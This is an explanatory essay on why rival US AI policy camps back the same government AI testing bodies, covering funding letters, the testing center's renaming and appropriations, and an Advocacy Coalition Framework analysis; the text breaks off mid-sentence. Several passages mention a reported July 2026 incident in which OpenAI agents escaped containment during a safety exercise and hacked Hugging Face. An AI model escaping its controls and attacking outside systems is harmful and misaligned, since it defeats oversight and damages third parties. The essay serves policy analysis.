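# Why rival AI policy camps support the same testing bodies, and what that support costs

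## Who are the rival camps, and which testing bodies do they share?

Several governments run public bodies that test AI models. These bodies measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then report the results, but they can't order anyone to act on them. The United States has one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both work mostly on frontier models, the most capable systems available. People who follow AI policy disagree sharply about what else government should do about these models. Their proposals range from banning the next generation to leaving developers alone, but many of them want the testing bodies to have more money.

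In May 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and 23 other organisations asked the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter two years earlier had called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that later published Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a proposal for voluntary testing in place of a government mandate. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the AI company Anthropic also signed. More than 80 organisations, companies and universities had made a similar request in April 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), and 26 organisations made another in April 2026, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation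 (2026). Signing a funding letter takes little effort, so these lists are better evidence that the signers had no objection than that they cared strongly.

Opponents of a ban have endorsed legislation as well as signed letters. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called the ban "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). In the same statement he asked Congress to keep strengthening safety research, testing and security work. An ITIF center had already endorsed a Senate bill to write the US testing body into law. The Office of Sen. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes that endorsement and one from the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief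 executive argued that American leadership means nothing if nobody can trust the models.

### Four camps

A camp, as the word is used here, is a loose group with a shared view of AI policy. Nobody keeps a membership list.

People in the risk-focused camp fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Sanders cited the episode when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The camp wants law that can stop a model. The bill that Sanders and Casar describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator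 had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The campaign group ControlAI also lobbies for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it supports a milder bill too, the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would require companies to keep the means to shut their models down, report serious incidents and submit systems for testing before deployment, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary for people phoning their representatives. Others in the camp have made smaller requests. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* calls for money and formal authorization for the testing body that already existed.

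The innovation-first camp worries more about bad rules than about the models. Its members expect AI to speed up medicine and science and to lower costs, and they fear that the United States will lose its lead to China. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), Thierer warned a House subcommittee against the "Europeanization" of American technology policy and urged Congress to pass a national framework promptly. His central proposal, as summarized in R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, is preemption, under which federal law would displace state rules on frontier models and algorithmic bias. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also wants Congress to govern how companies develop models, with the states policing harmful uses. It would limit compulsory disclosure to a few basic facts, such as who built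 a model and when. Yet the firm also suggests that a federal technical office should test and benchmark models for abilities that matter to national security, so that policy rests on "evidence, not headlines".

These two camps may differ less over values than their rhetoric suggests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about AI. On existential risk, the speakers differed over forecasts and causes but seldom over present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The finding applies only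 loosely to the policy camps, because podcast guests are not lobbyists and the method captures the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they hold.

Members of the accountability camp focus on harm to workers, tenants, children and consumers, and on the power of the companies responsible. They want law that lets injured people and public authorities hold those companies to account. Because Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI law, they consider state laws very important. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress* announced a letter in which more than 250 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla and the Children's Advocacy Institute, opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to a defense bill. This position conflicts directly with that of the innovation-first camp, in which Thierer wants Congress to displace state protections such as mandatory audits and impact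 assessments for algorithmic bias.

The national-security camp sees frontier AI as a source of power for states and of weapons for their enemies, and it complains that the government knows too little. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that technical expertise sits in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information sharing will probably not be enough as those companies have more to lose by being open. It called for the government to improve its situational awareness, its ability to adjust policy quickly and its response to incidents. Some senators who share the worry wrote in a letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that the federal government "cannot be passive" after the OpenAI escape, and complained that the administration's improvised approach could push customers towards Chinese models.

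Many people and groups fit more than one camp. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law, and the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data ...* quotes the bill's concern for working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity" in a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a risk-focused group, based its advice to the White House on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness, which are national-security terms. Party doesn't reliably predict someone's camp either. The conservative group Humans First supports mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

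The AI companies do not belong to any one camp. Anthropic signed the 2025 letter, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US testing body more money and support. In June 2026, OpenAI also proposed a federal framework that would preempt state laws, as the innovation-first camp demands, while giving the testing body a part in assessing extreme risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to the proposal's timing, because Congress could displace state laws at once, while there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). OpenAI would have the testing body develop those methods later, together with the companies whose models it measures.

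### What a testing body does

Testing begins with access to a model, which developers in the United States grant voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers followed in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports this arrangement and opposes any "regulatory choke point". Ball and Frazier argued that the administration had no authority to compel vetting, but that developers could choose to share models with materially new capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 kept access voluntary. It created a framework under which the government asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Foreign models are a partial exception, because testers don't need permission to examine a model whose weights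 are public.

The testers then set the model tasks and record how it performs. In a cyber test, they might put it in a replica of a computer network and see how far it can break in. In a biology test, they might check whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. They may also try prompts meant to get around its safeguards. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since other people with more time or better methods might still get the model to succeed.

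The last step is the report, which can go to the developer, other parts of government or the public. The US center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The same article compares AI testing with car safety testing. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data and then set national safety standards that car makers must meet. The AI testers have no power to set such standards, so a developer may read the center's findings and release the model anyway.

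Licensing would change that. A developer would need permission before release, and a bad result could block the release. The think tank Third Way wants this. Its paper *Check Before Launch* proposes that no model should reach the public if it fails a compulsory review. Such a rule is a trigger, meaning a test result automatically brings a legal consequence. Third Way also signed the 2026 funding letter, so it supports the voluntary body while arguing that voluntary review will not last.

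Enforcement means penalties for breaking a rule. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would subject frontier developers to outside audits and a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Government can also issue direct orders under existing law. The Commerce Department invoked a rarely used authority to issue such an order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, according to the senators' letter. NIST is part of the same department, but its testing of models is a separate function from issuing orders to their developers.

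Liability applies after harm has occurred. The injured person sues or a prosecutor brings a case, and a court decides who must pay or face punishment. Andreessen Horowitz accepts at least this form of liability, arguing that the laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection should apply in full when someone breaks them with AI. A testing body's findings might serve as evidence in such a case, but the body does not decide who is at fault.

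### Names and dates

The US center has had three names. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the core mission, but the Federation of American Scientists saw a shift from safety to security. By 12 October 2026, Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, President Trump had declared "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, according to Lawler (2026) in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*.

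| Date | Body | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US center | US AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute |
| November 2024 | International network, first meeting | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | UK institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US center | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | US center | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

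### How Congress pays for the US center

In US law, an authorization is the statute that sets up or permits a program, and an appropriation is a separate law that gives the program money for a year. A program can have either one without the other. The US center has money but no statute of its own, because it exists by executive decision. Codifying it would mean putting it into statute, so that a future Commerce Secretary could not simply close it.

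On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought that was too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet know how much the center needs. The advocacy groups addressed their letters to the appropriators because only they can provide the money that a bill authorizes.

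Congress funds NIST through the annual act for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* explains. Funding may lapse if Congress has not agreed by 1 October, when the federal fiscal year starts. Congress can avoid a lapse with a continuing resolution, which largely carries the old terms forward. It did so for fiscal 2025, and the center kept the $10 million limit Congress had set the year before.

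For fiscal 2026, Congress required NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science and allowed it to spend "up to $10,000,000" on expanding that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. News reports and advocates often describe the $10 million as the center's allocation, but it is the maximum under this instruction, and NIST may spend less.

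Congress can write a minimum into a spending act. The fiscal 2027 spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), for example, reserves "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade duties against China. The center's maximum for 2026 is instead in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the act, where Congress tells agencies how it wants them to use the money. Committee reports contain similar instructions. In the statement for another of that year's spending bills, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, the negotiators gave the House report's language the same weight as their own and told agencies to comply with it unless the statement directed otherwise.

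Agencies have reason to follow such instructions because the same committees decide the next year's funding. In the 2026 Commerce act, Congress also directed agencies to follow the statement and barred them from cutting a listed program without the committees' approval. The wording of the ceiling alone would allow NIST to give the center much less than $10 million, but the rule against unapproved cuts would probably require it to ask the committees first.

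## How does the Advocacy Coalition Framework explain alliances and rivalry?

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) in the 1980s to explain conflicts in which the same people argue for years over a technical subject and each side has its own experts. According to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith were unhappy with research that described policymaking as a series of stages, from setting an agenda to carrying out a law. The stages put events in order but didn't explain why a policy changed. The two men also wanted scholars to take scientific and technical information more seriously.

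Sabatier presented the framework in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) as a model of policymaking over a decade or more. He chose a long period because new research seldom changes a law within a year or two. Instead, it changes how officials and lobbyists think about a problem. A scholar who follows a single session of Congress may miss this change or mistake a temporary defeat for a permanent one.

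### Beliefs and coalitions

Sabatier's unit of study is the policy subsystem, the people and organisations regularly involved in one policy issue in one territory. It includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers and journalists who try to influence the outcome. American AI policy could be one subsystem and British AI policy another.

The Advocacy Coalition Framework divides people's beliefs into three levels, which *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) describes in its review of the theory. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every issue, such as how far to trust governments or markets. Sabatier compared a change at this level to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs cover the whole of one issue, including how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare comes first and who should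 deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern particular instruments, budgets and rules. In AI policy, the view that government must be able to stop a dangerous model is a policy core belief, while a view about whether NIST should spend $10 million or $50 million on testing is secondary.

Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* that the levels are harder to separate in practice. Someone who objects on principle to any federal role in software might treat even a voluntary testing body as a policy core question.

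Members of an advocacy coalition share beliefs and also coordinate their activity to a real degree over time, according to the original definition quoted in the textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions*. Coordination can be close, as when groups draft a bill together and divide up the lobbying, or loose, as when one group watches an ally and adjusts its own plans. A camp needs only a shared outlook, so none of the four AI camps counts as a coalition until someone shows that its members coordinate. The joint funding letters for NIST are some evidence of coordination, since someone had to circulate the text and collect signatures, but a group can sign such a letter without changing anything else it does.

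Coalitions compete using whatever resources they have. Legal authority is valuable because an official who agrees with a coalition can make decisions that a lobbyist cannot. Money, information, public opinion, skilful leaders and supporters who will phone their representatives also help. Test results are information, so a group may want a testing body because it expects the results to favour its side, and its opponents can expect the same until the results arrive.

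Some participants care more about limiting the conflict than about who wins. Sabatier called them policy brokers. A committee chair or a senior civil servant may act as a broker by seeking a compromise that both coalitions can accept.

Brokers have a difficult job, partly because people in a long conflict come to see their opponents as more hostile and more powerful than they are, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the devil shift. They judge evidence by whether it fits what they already believe, so an opponent who reads it differently starts to look dishonest. They also remember defeats better than victories, which makes the other side look stronger. A safety campaigner might then suspect industry influence behind every voluntary scheme, while a developer might see every test as the start of licensing. People who feel threatened stay close to their allies and distrust offers from the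 other side.

### Four paths to policy change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected major policy change to be rare because people rarely give up their policy core beliefs. By major change they meant a change in the policy core of a government program. A new budget or reporting rule is usually a minor change. Congress would make a minor change if it doubled the US center's budget and a major one if it required a license for every frontier model.

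Major change can follow a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession, a war or an election that brings in a new government. It can also follow a shock inside the subsystem, such as an accident that makes existing policy look like a failure. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was an internal shock. After either kind of shock, a coalition still has to persuade people that the event proves its point and have a proposal ready. Sanders used the attack to argue for a ban, but people who prefer voluntary testing could cite it as a reason for more tests.

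Learning is a slower path. People revise their beliefs after experience or new information, most easily when the information comes from an ally. Learning across coalitions is less common and mostly affects secondary beliefs.

Sabatier and Christopher Weible added negotiated agreement to the framework in 2007, along with shocks inside the subsystem. In a negotiated agreement, coalitions that have fought for years accept a major change even though neither has won. For this to happen, each side must find the present situation unacceptable and see no better way to win, a position known as a hurting stalemate. All the important groups must take part, because an excluded group can wreck the agreement later. A neutral mediator, a rule that everyone must consent, and money from more than one side all help. The same people have to keep meeting long enough to build some trust. Much of the dispute must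 also be about facts, because data can't settle a conflict of values.

Rival groups are less likely to agree when they can take their dispute elsewhere. An American group that loses an argument about AI in Congress can turn to a state legislature, a court or the White House, so it has less reason to compromise. Federal preemption of state AI laws would remove state legislatures as an option.

Learning across coalitions depends on three conditions. First, the conflict must be moderate. If nobody cares about a question, nobody funds research on it, but if both sides have their policy core at stake, each uses its experts to attack the other. Second, the question must be tractable, with data and theories that both sides accept. Physical quantities are easier to study in this way than social questions, partly because researchers can run controlled experiments. Third, the experts need a forum with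 enough prestige to attract people from both coalitions, where professional standards govern the argument.

AI testing meets these conditions only in part. Testers can repeat an experiment on a model, but nobody can repeat its release to millions of people. Tests also do little to settle disputes over forecasts, such as those Koçak and colleagues found between optimists and pessimists, because testing today's models gives only indirect evidence about the future. A test could change someone's view of a particular danger, such as a model helping with a cyberattack, well before it changed their view of AI as a whole.

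### Three readings of shared support

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected a coalition to give up secondary beliefs before it admitted any weakness in its policy core. A group that wants licensing and a group that opposes it may therefore both accept a voluntary test without changing their positions on licensing. Since a testing body is a policy instrument, the two can support it without sharing an aim. The theory allows three readings of such support.

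The supporters may be one coalition. If so, they would share policy core beliefs about AI, including how serious the danger is and how far government should go, and their public quarrels would concern details. They would also work together on matters other than testing and keep the same allies for years.

The rival coalitions may instead have fought to a stalemate and then reached a negotiated agreement. One might have dropped its demand for licensing, for example, in return for a permanent, well-funded testing body. A bargain like this leaves evidence, such as meetings between the two sides and concessions that at least one side did not want to make.

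In an alliance of convenience, each group backs the testing body for its own reasons and gives up nothing in exchange. The groups do not need to share beliefs: one hopes the results will justify a law, while another hopes testing will make a law unnecessary. They can leave this disagreement unresolved as long as the results have no legal consequences.

If Congress took up a bill to block the release of any model that failed a test, the supporters' reactions would help show which reading is right. If they were one coalition, they would mostly stay together and argue about where to set the threshold. If they had a negotiated agreement, both sides would treat the bill as a breach, and even those who liked the idea would hold back or offer something in exchange. If they were in an alliance of convenience, they would divide according to their original aims. Some would welcome the bill, and others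 would fight it and might turn against the testing body as well.

A split would not prove that the alliance had been one of convenience, since coalitions based on shared beliefs also break up. The record of earlier meetings and concessions matters too. Anyone applying the test has to decide which beliefs are core before looking at what each group conceded. Otherwise the hypothesis can't fail, because any belief a group gave up will look secondary rather than core.

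### How well the hypotheses have held up

Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014, twice the 80 an earlier review had found for the previous two decades. These counts show that researchers find the framework useful, but they don't show whether its hypotheses are right.

The evidence for the hypotheses is favourable but uneven. Ingold and colleagues report that many applications confirm the hierarchy of beliefs and find more agreement within coalitions on the policy core than on secondary matters. Some found the reverse. The conflict sometimes comes from how researchers define and measure the two levels, so the difficulty of separating core from secondary beliefs affects the evidence as well as the theory.

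Research also broadly supports the idea that people coordinate with those who share their beliefs. The pattern is stronger where coalitions are in open conflict than where they collaborate, perhaps because a threatening opponent drives like-minded people together.

The theory of policy change is harder to assess. *Policy Change*, a review of 148 policy processes in 67 articles, found that researchers often combined several of the theory's main paths to explain a single change. A change may well have several causes, but a theory that can invoke a shock, learning or negotiation could accommodate all but a few changes.

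A handbook chapter, *The advocacy coalition framework* (2018), describes the ACF as largely an account of how people form beliefs and how those beliefs feed into policy. The chapter reverses the framework's hypotheses to test how informative they are, and concludes that most are relatively trivial and that empirical confirmation is scarce. The hypothesis about secondary beliefs can be criticized as trivial, since few people would expect a group to abandon its central purpose before its preferred budget. It still helps explain support for testing bodies because it directs attention to what each group refuses to concede, but it can't show which of the three readings is correct without evidence about the particular case.

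### Self-interest

Sabatier originally treated shared beliefs as the main reason that people coordinate. Critics have long complained that this underplays self-interest, since a company may back a policy to make money and an agency may back one to gain staff. Wesche and colleagues narrowed 742 works on the framework to 45 about coordination and found that trust and access to resources matter alongside beliefs. More recently, *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) argues that emotional attachment can tie a policymaker to a coalition before their beliefs align.

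Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, try to repair the theory by adding "material beliefs". These concern short-term benefits to a person or their group, such as money or political influence, whereas purposive beliefs concern longer-term benefits to society. Pechmann and Hinkel studied how Germany dealt with roughly 1.6 million tonnes of munitions left in its waters after the Second World War, covering the period from 2000 to 2021. For years the authorities removed munitions only when they posed an immediate danger.

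One coalition dominated at first, and material beliefs helped keep the policy unchanged. Rival coalitions then formed, and eventually people who saw financial or political opportunities in systematic clearance worked for it alongside people who wanted to protect the environment. Bargaining between the old opponents explains only part of this change. Coalitions also dissolved, new participants arrived, and the interests of some came to match the purposes of others.

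The alliance of convenience in this case did change policy, which suggests that such alliances can be stronger than their name implies. The case also makes motives harder to judge. Pechmann and Hinkel found that both kinds of participant can feel constrained in expressing beliefs of their own type and freer in expressing the other side's. An AI company might then talk more readily about public safety than about its wish to avoid fifty sets of state rules. The reasons a group gives in a funding letter are therefore weak evidence of why it signed. Its actions when its interests conflict with its stated purpose are better evidence.

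### Young subsystems

The ACF works best on long-running conflicts, where the participants know the issue and one another. Ingold and colleagues use three signs to identify a nascent subsystem: the issue or its framing is new, little or no policy exists yet, and nobody is sure which level of government should act. American AI policy shows at least the last two, since Congress has passed no comprehensive law and the fight over preemption continues.

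In young subsystems, people may not yet know what they think about particular policy instruments, or who agrees with them. Earlier researchers expected these conditions to produce "coalitions of convenience", whose members work together without necessarily sharing beliefs. To test this, Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three Swiss issues: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organisations), food waste (47) and antimicrobial resistance (37). They asked each organisation to rank broad priorities such as public health and economic efficiency, rate a list of policy instruments, and name the other organisations with which it strongly coordinated. They then sorted the organisations into two groups by their priorities and, separately, into two groups by their ratings of the instruments.

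Sorting the organisations by their priorities produced different groups from sorting them by the instruments they favoured in all three cases. On fracking, six green groups and left-wing or green parties stood apart in their priorities. On instruments, they were part of a large majority that favoured restrictions, and four other organisations stood apart because they opposed a ban. On food waste and antimicrobial resistance, the organisations had similar priorities but disagreed about instruments. These two cases reverse the pattern with AI testing bodies, where people with different aims support the same instrument. They also show that instruments are not always easy to concede.

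Coordination crossed these lines too. In the fracking case, the majority reported 36 percent of all possible links to the four opponents of a ban, but only 30 percent of the possible links among its own members. The four opponents reported 58 percent among themselves, though that is only seven of twelve possible links. Each survey covered its issue at a single point in time, so the results show that beliefs did not fit together neatly, but not how quickly they were changing. The researchers also did not run the same survey on an older issue for comparison.

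*A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) points out that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith recognised that young subsystems have vague and shifting beliefs, but did not explain how those beliefs settle. Later researchers suggest that people build on shared deep core beliefs and earlier collaborations, and take cues from influential figures and scientists. So groups that work together on AI testing for convenience could eventually become a coalition.

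This makes a proposed trigger a weaker test. Groups might split over the first such bill because they have not worked out their views on triggers, even if they agree about the danger. A split along the same lines on several bills over several years would be much better evidence.

### Studies of AI policy

Germany's early debate on AI had the features of a young subsystem. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2018. In the year before and the year after, people who spoke about AI in newspapers, parliament and a government consultation repeatedly raised the same issues, chiefly technology, commerce and education. The policy instruments they discussed varied with the setting. Newspapers gave most space to regulation and to action by companies and other private bodies, while members of parliament talked more about investment, incentives, information and education. The separate debates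 showed some signs of converging, but two years is a short time to see a subsystem form.

In a conference paper, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author used the ACF to explain why the United States had so little binding regulation of AI under President Biden. They coded the beliefs, resources and strategies of two coalitions. The "innovation regulationists" took a libertarian stance and wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. They conclude that the innovation regulationists steered policy towards limited regulation.

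The conclusion is plausible, but a coalition can get the outcome it wanted without having caused it. Congress fails to pass laws on many subjects, and inaction would also have produced limited regulation. Biden's term lasted four years, well short of the decade that Sabatier recommended studying. Dividing groups into two sides also leaves no obvious place for one that opposes binding rules but asks for more public money for testing, although the US testing body was set up during Biden's term.

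Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, deal more directly with agreement between opponents. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. They also used votes, hearings and testimony to follow four debates over AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

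In the survey, 45 percent of legislators supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing government capacity and expertise in AI. A public testing body is a form of that expertise, so its appeal across parties is not assured. The parties may also disagree more about company assessments than the survey shows, because only about 43 respondents were Democrats and a sample of that size could easily miss a ten-point gap.

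In these debates, legislators reached agreement by asking for less. In Idaho, a Republican sponsor wanted to require proof that the software used to assess defendants before trial was free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem. The legislature passed the bill unanimously after the sponsor's side dropped that requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect the documents behind the software. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

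Two Colorado laws suggest that mild instruments do not always attract agreement. In 2021 the legislature required insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report the results, again without enforcement, and the vote followed party lines. The next year it temporarily barred police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition, a much stronger measure, yet it won more Republican votes. Six academics had supported it, whereas none had testified on the insurance bill, and the debate was less about race. A requirement to measure something can divide the parties when they already disagree about what is being measured.

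Jacobson and colleagues say people are "subsystem shopping" when they attach a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the least resistance. AI suits this well because it touches so many areas. Advocates can present a test of the same model as measurement science, national security or civil rights, and who objects may depend on that choice.

The researchers also describe weak instruments, such as notification, as a "lowest common denominator" between the parties. Democrats may accept one as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to keep stronger rules out. The researchers suggest that the result could be a "pseudo-consensus" that fails once legislators consider more detailed regulation. Such an agreement is close to an alliance of convenience. This interpretation is based on what legislators said in a handful of debates, however, and the study covered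 only bills that became law. It left out agreements that collapsed before a final vote, which might show more clearly what each side had wanted.

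## What does each camp want from the testing bodies?

On 21 October 2024, 66 organisations asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led the letter. ITI is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for safeguards on AI. Those who signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, and the Center for AI Policy, which focuses on AI risk. The signers wanted an institute that would test models before release, and warned that without one the United States might let other countries write the rules.

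Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* gives the two lead organisations' presidents' reasons for supporting the same bill. Brad Carson of ARI said that government had to lead on the voluntary standards and testing behind AI safety. Jason Oxman of ITI wanted certainty about the institute's role in "advancing U.S. AI innovation and adoption". His statement was about growth and did not mention danger.

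In their April 2026 funding letter to the senior Republicans and Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations argued that NIST's test methods and standards are "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". No member of Congress signed the letter, so it can't show which party supports the center, and legislation is better evidence. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the 2024 bill to codify the institute, and two more senators from each party had joined them by the time the Senate Commerce Committee published *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. In 2026 Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supported amendments to raise the center's authorized funding, and he added in *Opening Statement of Chairman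 Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be higher still.

### Reasons for the same request

Risk-focused groups want early warning. The Center for AI Policy pointed to a 2024 presidential memorandum that told the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and report its findings to the president's national security adviser. That way, a dangerous result would reach someone with the power to act on it, which the testers lacked. The group also complained that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs.

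Some of these groups treat the testing body as a first step. The Alliance for Secure AI supports federal and state safety laws, as its senior policy manager wrote in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Its chief executive endorsed the Senate codification bill in a statement collected by the Office of Sen. Young, and asked Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's full impact on workers and families.

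Business groups and security-minded politicians talk more about keeping America's lead. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade association, backed the same bill because it would help reduce national security risks and promote "trusted U.S. AI tech abroad". SIIA complained that the UK institute had ten times the staff and money of the US center. The gap may have been smaller. Five months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Babin connected the center with protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. When NIST announced new testing agreements with developers in May 2026, Chris Fall, then the center's director, called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security.

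For much of the innovation-first camp, a federal testing body helps to justify removing state laws. Thierer complained to Congress of a "confusing patchwork" of state proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation, which signed the 2025 funding letter, accepts that Congress should not displace those laws without replacing them. Its *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus that preemption must come with a national framework. A center that tests frontier models could be part of that framework.

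The federal technical office that a16z proposes would measure whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control. Loss of control is the risk-focused camp's central fear, so the two camps want some of the same tests, but they expect different things from the results. a16z wants evidence about "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people can already do, so that government doesn't overreact. It also argues that AI creates no net new cyber risk because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. A risk-focused group would more likely expect the tests to reveal a danger that existing law can't handle.

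Accountability groups have reason to want a check on what companies claim about their own products. Public Knowledge co-led the April 2024 funding letter with ARI, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and BSA, a software trade association (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*). New America's Open Technology Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed a joint letter in 2026. The joint letters describe only in general terms what such groups want from NIST, which the 2026 signers called "trusted and impartial". Anthropic's *Policy* page states the argument for an outside check more plainly: "AI companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe."

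These purposes require different things of a testing body. Early warning requires access to unreleased models and a quick route to senior officials, but its findings need not be public. A check on company claims is of little use unless outsiders can read the results. The center would need a permanent role in statute to replace state law, but that matters much less to someone who only wants a cyber test done before next month's release.

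### What the developers propose

Anthropic asked for public testing before the US center existed. Its *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) proposed raising NIST's AI funding by $15 million and called measurement "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". It described the increase as "shovel ready" when others were calling for new agencies or a pause in development. In written answers to a House committee, Anthropic (2025) said the center should set standards for testing frontier models for national security concerns.

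OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the October 2024 letter, and in June 2026 both published plans for federal law. Both plans would require developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both companies want outside experts to examine the work. The plans differ on who could stop a release and what would happen to state law.

OpenAI would first write the center into law and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the center had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The testers could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If the center missed the legal deadline for an evaluation because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release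 the model without penalty.

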